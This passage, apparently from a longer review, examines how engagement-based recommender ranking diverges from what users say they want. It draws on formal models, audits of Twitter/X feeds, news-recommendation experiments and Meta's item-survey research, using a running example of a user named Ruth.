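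Users can also try to correct the system by skipping what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. If she spends ten minutes on each quarrel and four on each repair guide, and opens every guide, she has to refuse more than 60% of the quarrels before guides become the better choice for a platform that maximises viewing time. Each time she refuses, she gives up something she would have enjoyed a little. Shirali proves that this effort is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that others end up following the algorithm's objective instead. Adding a small button that takes an extra click and gives no direct benefit greatly reduces how far ahead users must plan, because it lets them signal disinterest without leaving. Ruth's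 reactions can therefore become better evidence of what she wants, but only if she makes this effort.

### Inferring value from when users return

In the Kleinberg model, a user either visits or stays away. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues use more detailed evidence, the times at which a user returns. They expect a worthwhile session to cause a long-lasting increase in the user's chance of returning, and a merely tempting one to cause a large increase that soon fades.

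They express this with a temporal point process, which is a model of events that occur at random times. Its central quantity is the intensity λ(t), the rate at which visits are expected at time t given all the earlier ones. They use a type called a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. For one user, the intensity is

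λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s)) ]

The sum runs over the times s of the user's earlier visits. The base rate μ covers visits unrelated to earlier ones. For each earlier visit, α₁ is the expected number of further visits it triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the expected number it triggers through utility, meaning the value that system 2 got from it. Both depend on how well the session's content matched two hidden descriptions of the user, one of what she finds moreish and one of what she finds useful. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ > β₂.

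In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. Suppose the unit of time is a day, and that one session of quarrels and one of repair videos each trigger 0.3 further visits on average, the first purely through impulse and the second purely through utility. Ruth's rate of return rises by 1.2 visits a day immediately after the quarrels and by 0.3 immediately after the repair videos. One day later, the increase is 0.02 for the quarrels and 0.11 for the repair videos. A platform that only counted return visits would rate the two sessions equally, but it could distinguish them by looking at when the visits occurred.

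Agarwal and colleagues prove that if four conditions hold, only one set of parameters fits a given pattern of visits, and standard estimation converges on it as data accumulate. The two decay rates must differ. The platform must have an accurate description of every item, and the user must have seen a wide enough variety of content. Finally, the content shown in each session must not depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. This last condition is hard to meet, since most recommenders learn from every visit and change the feed accordingly.

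All the evidence so far comes from data that Agarwal and colleagues generated with their own model. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by the sum of impulse and utility, which stood in for engagement, lost almost half of that utility even when the two conflicted only slightly. When the researchers set the decay rates equal, the estimates of what the user found moreish and useful became very poor. The experiment that varied the decay rates used about a million visits by a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app twenty times a day would need 140 years to make that many visits, so the method would need to pool data from similar users, as the researchers suggest.

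Even with enough data, the method can only separate a fast effect from a slow one. The researchers call the slow effect utility because they assume that impulse never lasts. Habit is an exception. If months of quarrels have left Ruth in the habit of opening the app at breakfast, the model would count their lasting effect on her visits as utility. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction and that users may keep returning while their goals go unmet. Notifications could cause the same error. If the platform alerts Ruth the next day that somebody has answered her in a quarrel, she returns on impulse, but the delay makes the visit look considered.

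The model can also make the opposite mistake. A guide that fixes Ruth's tap for good may give her no reason to come back, and the model would rate it as useless. The researchers expect the method to be a better target than engagement on average, citing earlier findings that utility and long-term retention go together. That is plausible for entertainment or news, where a satisfied user soon wants more, but less so for content that solves a problem once.

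### When users choose consistently

Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict, because a click shows that a user preferred an item to the alternatives but not by how much. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study this in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, using a discrete-choice model in which a user repeatedly picks one option from a short list.

The platform shows two items at a time, and the user takes the better of them or neither. Popular items have the same positive base value for everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a small share of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else. If the share of fans is f, a niche item has a base value of (1 − f)/f to each fan, so its average base value over all users is zero. The value of every option, including taking neither, also varies randomly with taste. Engagement is the probability that the user takes an item, and utility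 is the expected value of the option chosen.

Suppose 1% of users are fans of niche items, and popular items have a base value of 1. A user who sees two popular items chooses one of them 84% of the time, with an expected utility of 1.86. A fan who sees a niche item chooses it almost every time and gets a utility of about 99. Showing a fan a niche item instead of the popular ones therefore raises their engagement by at most 16 percentage points but multiplies their utility by more than fifty. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a feed that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item.

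The proposed policy, PEAR, begins by showing one popular and one niche item. It then updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan, and switches to two popular items if the estimate drops below its starting value. The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items when fans are very rare. The discount factor is how much the platform values each visit relative to the one before, so a value close to 1 means the platform plans far ahead.

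| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss is small because the trial is short. In this limit, a fan almost never passes over a niche item, so one refusal is enough to show that a user isn't a fan, and most users see a niche item only once or twice. Real users overlook things they would have loved, so a real trial would have to last longer.

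The 53% gain also depends heavily on how the model defines fans. As fans become rarer, each gains proportionally more, so their total contribution never shrinks. With one fan in a thousand users, that fan values a niche item at 999 times the base value of a popular one. The gain also varies with the value of popular items, falling to about 27% if that value is 3 instead of 1. Besbes and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, where they test a simpler policy. It shows one item of each type for a fixed period and then only the type the user chose more often. When few users liked niche items, this policy again lost very little engagement and produced a large gain in utility.

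Both policies infer utility from choices rather than measuring it. This works here because the model assumes that people choose what is best for them. If Ruth kept choosing quarrels on impulse, the simpler policy would treat them as her preference and show her nothing else. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work.

### The case for engagement

Engagement data are more plentiful than survey data and harder to fake. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observation does, too little to judge every change to a platform by surveys alone. Anyone can tap "worthwhile" without meaning it, but faking interest in a long video takes time. In Shirali's model, users who want to mislead the algorithm about what tempts them have to go without things they would have enjoyed.

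Engagement is often informative as well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best a platform can do for its users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, and they give a limit on the loss. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible feed would keep Ruth watching for eight videos. Maximising engagement would then reduce the value she gets per visit by at most about 0.9, out of roughly 8. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, engagement ranking also did better as the share of useful items in the catalogue grew. A platform with a good catalogue and little moreish content may therefore gain little from replacing engagement ranking.

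The models show that engagement and value can diverge even on a well-meaning platform, with or without impulsive users, and that records of session length may not reveal it. They don't show how often this happens on real feeds. Kleinberg, Agarwal, Besbes and their colleagues chose the values of p, q and the share of fans, and did not fit their models to data from a real platform. If impulsive reactions dominate the data, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues, the problem is common, but that paper offers no new measurements.

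Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that the preferences of the deliberate self, or system 2, are the ones that count. But Ruth might be a tired perfectionist who, on reflection, resents every minute of rest. Their model also assumes that users are static, so it can't represent a feed that gradually changes what users want on reflection. Researchers can find out how large the gap between behaviour and endorsement is on real feeds only by comparing what the ranking selects with what users say about it.

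## Comparing engagement ranking with users' own judgements

To measure the gap on a working feed, a researcher needs to know which posts the ranking chose, which posts the user could have seen instead, and what the user thinks of both. Ratings of the chosen posts alone aren't enough. Say Ruth is glad of seven in ten posts in her feed. The ranking has helped her if she would have been glad of five in ten without it, but has made her feed worse if she would have been glad of nine.

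### An audit of Twitter

The most direct measurement of this kind dates from February 2023. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 US Twitter users through a crowd-working site. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, so they couldn't pick out the most striking results afterwards.

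Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and covered the page so that they didn't see the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This reverse-chronological feed is a natural baseline because Twitter offered it to users as an alternative. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both lists.

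Participants then judged all the tweets from both lists in a single random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. They also rated the emotions that the tweet's author expressed and those they felt themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they judged its leaning and whether it was hostile to the other side.

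Suppose Ruth says yes to seven of her ten engagement-ranked tweets, no to one, and is indifferent to two. Her average is 0.6. If she says yes to six of her ten chronological tweets, no to one, and is indifferent to three, her average is 0.5, so it is 0.1 higher with engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues calculated this difference for every participant and took the mean.

| Measure | Chronological | Engagement-ranked | Difference in standard deviations |
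|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Anger the author expressed (0 is none) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |

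The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation, which here measures how much participants' averages varied in the chronological feed. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking chose. The mean gain was 0.023 points, less than a quarter of Ruth's invented gain of 0.1, which required only one tweet in ten to move from "indifferent" to "yes". Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological feed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* describes an independent experiment later in 2023 with a similar result. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US participants to one feed or the other for seven weeks, and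 engagement rose among those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Engagement ranking therefore increases use of the platform but adds very little to the share of posts people say they want.

Engagement ranking failed most clearly on political tweets. Participants rated political tweets in the chronological feed about as highly as tweets in general, so they weren't simply tired of politics. But they gave lower ratings to the political tweets that engagement ranking picked. The writers of those tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than writers of political tweets in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that anger and hostility may explain the lower ratings. That is plausible, but the audit didn't vary one feature of a tweet at a time, so it can't show which feature put people off.

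The researchers expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious with the engagement feed, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but engagement ranking may have shaped it too. People often find accounts to follow because the algorithm shows them, and authors learn to write posts that it ranks highly. The audit could therefore understate the effect of engagement ranking. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. They spent about half an hour answering repetitive questions for $10. The researchers discarded 296 of the 2,026 completed surveys for failed attention checks, but they acknowledge that some of the remaining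 answers may reflect fatigue.

### Re-ranking tweets by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged. They kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This simulates a platform that ranks by stated preference and predicts it without error.

The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

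Asking people what they want may not produce a calmer and fairer feed, because some of what they say they want is agreement. Careless clicking therefore doesn't explain all political bias in feeds. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, but it defined groups by race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may still prefer their own political side even when they deliberate.

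The small pool of tweets may also partly explain the result. About half of the twenty were included because they attracted engagement, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. A platform ranking all its candidate posts would have many more civil ones to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, so a platform can often pursue other aims without overriding what users said. This was a simulation, and nobody used the re-ranked feed.

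### How the platform has changed

Twitter became X in July 2023, five months after the audit. Its ranking formula now uses fifteen predictions instead of ten, and gives replies less weight relative to likes. The model making the predictions has also changed, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the recent code, suggests that the basic method is the same.

The audit's figures therefore describe a ranking that no longer exists. The lower weight on replies may have made little difference, since reweighting achieved little in Li and Gao's simulation. Only a repeat of the audit would show whether people still dislike the political posts the system selects. The closest later evidence is from autumn 2024 and concerns a different question.

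### Comparing the feed with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what X promotes with what its users say matters to them in life. They recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample resembled the country. They measured values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford University, 2026).

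A browser extension collected each participant's For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the For You feed, an effect they call amplification. Posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society were more likely to appear, and posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature were less likely.

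They then compared these results with participants' own values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation between participants' values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. The average correlation between participants' values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.150. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited their values, but the algorithm's selection from those accounts tended slightly towards values they ranked lower.

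| Participants' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values participants thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The replication supports the result for Democrats and the difference between the parties. For Republicans, the correlation is close to zero and changes sign, so the results don't show that X works against everybody's values. The overall correlation of −0.150 is also weak. It means the values a person ranks highly are slightly more likely to be among those the algorithm holds back.

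Epstein and colleagues look for an explanation in participants' behavior during the 24 hours after their feeds were collected. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values. Replies showed no such relationship overall, and for Democrats it was slightly negative. The researchers suggest that people often reply to object, which earlier work calls the confrontation effect. If the algorithm counts the objection as interest, it will show the person more of the same, and they will object again. Epstein told 404 Media, for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that there "does seem to be some evidence" that such algorithms learn more from this rarer kind of engagement.

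The evidence that replies express disagreement is indirect, because it rests on mismatched values rather than the content of the replies. A person who ranks security low may still reply to a flood warning to say thank you. The sample for this part of the study was also small, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share applies to these 961 actions, the result depends on about 65 replies.

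The weight X gave to replies at the time is also uncertain. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2023 figure, in which one reply counted as much as 27 likes, but it was more than a year old when they collected their data. The loop could still operate at today's lower ratio. They describe their findings as consistent with a loop and call for experiments to test it, which is more cautious than 404 Media's headline.

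A person's values also don't fully determine their opinion of a post. Ruth might value caring for others most and still want to see a post about a burglary in her street, even though that post expresses a concern with security. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted particular tweets, while Epstein and colleagues inferred a mismatch from the kinds of value that posts express. The inference has an advantage because people's values probably depend less on their mood when asked. But a feed can fit a person's values without being worth their time, and a feed full of posts praising their principles might be dull.

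The method also seems to compare each person's values with the algorithm's general tendency, since the paper describes one amplification estimate for each value rather than a separate set for each user. If so, the study can't show how many individual feeds conflict with their users' values.

### How much two rankings overlap

Another way to measure the gap is to rank the same posts by engagement and by what users say they want, then compare the two orders. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using feeds re-ranked by the Schwartz values that users wanted to see more or less of. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of posts that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50%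 expected by chance.

The researchers conclude that current ranking algorithms fundamentally fail to reflect the values users want. However, the results varied widely across feeds, from −0.57 to 0.67, so the two rankings were fairly close for some people. Errors in labelling the values would also push the average towards zero, even if engagement ranking served people quite well.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 US social media users aged 19 to 24 build an alternative to the engagement-ranked feed by hand. In a preliminary survey, each participant had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly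 more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage with them more.

In an interview lasting about an hour, each participant chose one of three fictional people, such as an 18-year-old independent curious about politics, and described the values that should guide that person's feed. Participants then selected and ordered posts from a set of 15, explaining their choices aloud. Afterwards, they saw the same 15 posts ranked by the engagement they had originally received on Facebook.

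Kim and colleagues compared the feeds using rank-biased overlap. They calculated the share of posts the lists had in common in the top one, the top two, the top three, and so on, then averaged these shares. The average gives more weight to the top positions because people are more likely to see those posts. A score of 1 means the lists are identical.

Three posts drawn at random from the 15 would include, on average, 0.6 of the engagement feed's top three. If participants had ignored whatever makes posts popular, their feeds should have overlapped with the engagement feed about as much as random ones. The overlap was significantly lower, by 0.669 standard deviations, so participants tended to push down the posts that attracted the most engagement.

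Several choices in the design make this result more likely. The researchers filled much of the set with conspiracy theories, unreliable outlets and highly partisan pages, so anyone who removed the worst posts would probably remove popular ones. The engagement feed leaned right politically and the participants' feeds leaned left, so part of the distance may reflect ordinary political disagreement. The engagement feed also ranked posts by total reactions from everyone. A real platform would predict each user's reactions, so it might have placed the top posts much lower for these participants.

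Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose survey answers showed no gap, because they wanted to study how people understand the gap rather than how common it is. They counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality post despite giving that type of content one coin or none. Ten coins split evenly among eight posts is 1.25 each, so if every post counts as its own type, a person who gave one coin was nearly neutral. Of the 38 eligible people, 34 had a gap, probably because the standard is easy to meet.

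The interviews are more informative than the score. Participants most often wanted feeds to be balanced and accurate, and the feeds they designed had, on average, about as much political variety as the engagement feed. In the Twitter re-ranking, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences removed posts from political opponents. Kim and colleagues take the variety in their participants' feeds as a sign that following stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers. But their participants were choosing from a deliberately mixed set of posts and designing a feed for somebody else. Many people would recommend balanced news to an 18-year-old without reading it themselves.

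Four of the 20 participants built a feed much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking as a company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but didn't know which sources were reliable and chose attention-grabbing posts. A system that followed these two participants' choices of posts would not have given them the feed they wanted.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

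These studies compare feeds that people might see. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) goes further and reports an experiment in which a recommender targeted one kind of preference or the other.

The researchers asked 898 people to rate 52 posts linking to news articles. For each article, people gave one score out of 100 for how much they actually wanted to read it and another for how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models on these data to predict the two kinds of preference.

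In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave "read now" and "save for later" scores to 42 of the articles. The models then ranked the ten remaining articles for each person. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the article they were predicted to want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one of the ten. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

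The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" models would have picked different articles. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the "actual" model a celebrity paternity scandal. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
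|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All participants had to read the recommended article, even if they had chosen not to. This was artificial, but it meant that the later ratings didn't come only from people who had wanted to read it. After the reading, the ideal recommendations had advantages both among people who had chosen the article and among those who had not.

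This is the strongest evidence so far that a platform could successfully optimize for something other than clicks. However, people enjoyed the ideal articles less. They thought the ideal recommendations were good for them, but when they could choose between the recommended article and one picked at random from the ten, 60% chose the random one.

The benefit in the experiment is probably larger than a platform could expect. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed widely. Even so, the two models often picked the same article for a person. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 58% of people would have received different articles, so the average benefit across everyone would be a little over half of what the table shows. The "actual" model was also less effective than the "ideal" one. In a check on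 the training data, its picks scored only 4 points out of 100 higher on actual preference, while the ideal model's picks scored 15 points higher on ideal preference. A better engagement model might have led by more on clicks and enjoyment. But the researchers point out that a large platform could also predict ideal preferences more accurately than they did.

The ratings of being better off may also not measure the articles' effect on readers. Ideal recommendations led by 0.69 points before people had read anything and by 0.71 afterwards. The two questions differed slightly in wording, but reading the article seems to have changed very little. Participants may have reported what they already believed, that financial advice is good for people and gossip isn't, rather than an effect they noticed. An article on pensions can sound useful and still teach the reader nothing. The question about using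 the service again has a similar weakness, since it records an intention and nobody checked whether people came back.

### Immediate answers and considered ones

Khambatta and colleagues asked participants for their judgements within minutes of reading. Milli and colleagues asked while the tweet was still on the screen, and they asked whether participants wanted similar tweets in future rather than whether this one had been worthwhile. Both studies measured stated preferences, and participants had little opportunity to find out what the content would do for them. Kim's participants had the most time to think, but they were thinking about a fictional person. Epstein's participants reported values they had presumably held for years, but they did not judge individual posts.

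None of the studies asked people to judge a whole evening or month of use. In the Twitter audit, Ruth's evening of comic videos would have scored close to 1, even though she regretted the evening as a whole. The studies also gave people no extra facts about what they had seen, such as whether it later turned out to be false.

Reflection could narrow the gaps in these studies as well as widen them, so the gaps aren't a minimum. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that users may still prefer divisive or hostile content after reflecting. People may also give more respectable answers on the spot than they would stand by later, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

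A small addition to the Twitter audit could have tested this. The audit ran in four waves over 17 days, and 447 of the 806 participants took part more than once. The researchers could have shown returning participants some of their earlier tweets and asked whether seeing them had been worthwhile. Comparing those answers with the original ones would have shown how often people change their minds, and whether engagement ranking does better or worse when judged by the later answers.

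## Asking users what was worthwhile

Milli and colleagues paid people to judge about twenty tweets each, but a platform usually has to question unpaid users who opened the app for another reason. Its main tool is the item survey, a single question about one recommended item, shown in the feed. Few people answer these surveys. At Google, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues measured a response rate of about 2% in a large recommender (*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020). Members of the film-rating site MovieLens ignored 98.8% of three million prompts (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *You Know What You Will Like*, 2026). The short-video service in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires shown.

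With those last figures, if Ruth watched 200 videos every evening, she would see one question a night and answer fewer than eight a year. The platform therefore has to choose carefully what to ask her, about which videos, and when.

### Wording and scale

Meta's *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed comparison of three surveys about individual items. The researchers ran each survey separately in a video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

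| Survey | What users were asked | Scale | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like this | Very likely to very unlikely | 63,708 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | Completely to not at all | 76,263 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | A great deal to not at all | 58,872 |

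These questions can produce opposite rankings. Ruth might say that a video of strangers quarrelling matches her interests and that she is very likely to come back for more, but that it was barely worth her time. She might also say that a guide that helped her fix her tap was completely worth her time, although plumbing bores her and she doesn't plan to watch more about it. Worth Your Time is the closest of the three to endorsement. Interest Matching, which Meta has also used to train a ranking model, covers Ruth's tastes but not what she got out of the video.

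Small changes in wording matter too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reported on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used item surveys. Several participants had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry, and between asking "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

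Participants also said it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. They considered "worth your time" a low bar that doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile items from very worthwhile ones. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by offering a single negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding". The extra positive options help a ranking system choose among good videos, but they make the survey a poor basis for claims about satisfaction, since people tapping at random would choose a positive option 80% of the time.

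Before launching the Retentive Relevance survey, Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight people in the United States for about half an hour each. They asked participants what the question meant, which content they had in mind, how they chose an answer, and whether the options made answering easy. They report 87.5% agreement on the main points of comprehension. Eight interviews can expose a confusing question, but since all of them were in the United States, they couldn't show how people in the survey's other countries would understand it.

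For those countries, the researchers used back-translation. One translator puts the question into the local language, another translates it back, and the team compares the result with the original. This catches changes of meaning, but it is less likely to show whether people in one country choose "completely" more readily than people in another. A difference between two countries' averages may therefore not reflect a difference in satisfaction.

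### Including the videos people skip

Bakhshi and colleagues triggered their surveys at random, whether the user had watched, engaged with or skipped the video. The short-video questionnaire appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have seen enough to judge it. Christakopoulou and colleagues' survey is similarly limited because it samples items from the user's recent engagement history.

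Leaving skipped items out of the approval rate can make a feed look better as it gets worse. Suppose Ruth's feed shows her 100 videos. She watches 40 of them and finds 30 worthwhile, so the approval rate among watched videos is 75%. After a change to the ranking, she watches only 20 of 100 and finds 16 worthwhile. The approval rate rises to 80%, although she finds about half as many worthwhile videos and skips 80 instead of 60.

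Skipped videos are difficult to ask about because someone who left after two seconds can say whether a video matched their interests, but can hardly say whether watching it all would have been worth their time. Meta's survey showed a playable thumbnail above the question, which lets a conscientious user go back and check. A platform could also record how much of the video each person saw and analyse the answers separately for people who watched more or less of it.

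### What the Retentive Relevance study found

To see how much the surveys overlapped, Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers within each content category and correlated the averages. Retentive Relevance correlated at 0.63 with Worth Your Time and at 0.58 with Interest Matching. A correlation of 0.63 means one set of averages accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. These correlations compare users' views of categories, such as fashion or home repair, rather than their answers about the same video.

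The correlation between Retentive Relevance and Worth Your Time varied by subject. It averaged 0.69 for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself projects, but 0.51 for those about celebrities, technology and fashion. For the kinds of content people watched mainly out of interest, their intention to return was therefore a weaker guide to whether they thought their time was well spent.

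The researchers then tested whether a user's answer helped predict their return the next day. A user counted as returning if they watched more videos than the lightest 5% of active users. The baseline model used 28 days of the user's history, their activity on the same day, details of the video and demographic data. The researchers added the answers to one survey at a time to this model.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
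|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen user who returned than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only Retentive Relevance produced a statistically significant improvement. For low-signal users, who have little engagement history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

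Finally, the researchers trained a model to predict the answer for every user and video. In a 14-day A/B test, they used its predictions to raise or lower videos in the ranking. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% confidence interval (±0.026) that only just excludes zero. The paper labels all the test's results both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a count such as sessions. The like rate rose by 0.169 and the skip rate fell by 0.188. Complaints changed most, with reported content falling by 1.36, negative feedback by 1.527 and "not interested" responses by 2.6.

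The fall in complaints suggests that the new ranking showed people fewer videos they objected to, which is a benefit. But the published results don't include any survey answers from the test, so they don't show whether people found more of the feed worthwhile. The researchers also compared the new ranking only with the existing one. A ranking based on Worth Your Time might have reduced complaints just as much.

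### A survey chosen because it predicts return

Bakhshi and colleagues looked for a survey that would help the platform keep its users. They argue that existing surveys measure a video's worth in retrospect, whereas a platform optimising for retention needs to know what people intend to do next. They base the wording on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which intentions strongly predict actions. They also point out that the answers provide information that likes and viewing time don't, especially about users with little history, and that a stated intention is easier to interpret than a preference inferred from behaviour.

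These are good reasons for a platform that wants to predict who will come back, but they don't show that the survey measures endorsement. Next-day return is itself recorded behaviour, so choosing the survey that best predicts it means using engagement to decide which survey is valid. If Ruth says she is very likely to return for more quarrels and then does, her answer was accurate, but she may still wish she hadn't returned. A survey that perfectly captured what she endorses would fail to predict her return if she watched the quarrels out of habit.

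Worth Your Time answers didn't improve the forecast, but their correlation with Retentive Relevance shows that they aren't pure noise. This weakens the defense that the test at least weeds out meaningless answers, such as careless taps. If Retentive Relevance predicted return because of what it shares with Worth Your Time, then Worth Your Time should have improved the forecast too, though by less. Since it didn't, Retentive Relevance seems to predict return mostly through something other than whether the video was worthwhile. This inference is tentative, because the correlation comes from averages over categories and the forecast from single answers.

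Users' answers about whether they will return may partly reflect their plans. A user who is about to spend a week without a phone signal will say she is unlikely to return, whatever she has just watched. A platform could test this by asking a random group how likely they are to open the app tomorrow, without mentioning a video. If those answers predicted return equally well, asking about a video would not improve the prediction.

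Platforms have other reasons to choose a survey question for the results it gives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several had tried different wordings to find questions that matched their existing measures of content quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with measures of misinformation. The workshop paper points out that a platform can use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but a platform that chose its question for this purpose shouldn't present the result as something it learned from its users.

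Over longer periods, too, users' ratings of what was worthwhile do not always correlate with whether they return. Platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that the correlation depended on the survey's wording and on how they defined retention. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results cover only short-term return and do not establish longer-run value to users.

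It would be better to test an endorsement survey against more careful judgements by the same people. A platform could give a few hundred users the relevant facts and time to think, then interview them about videos they had rated in the feed. The best item survey would be the one whose quick answers came closest to the interview answers.

### Weighting the answers people give

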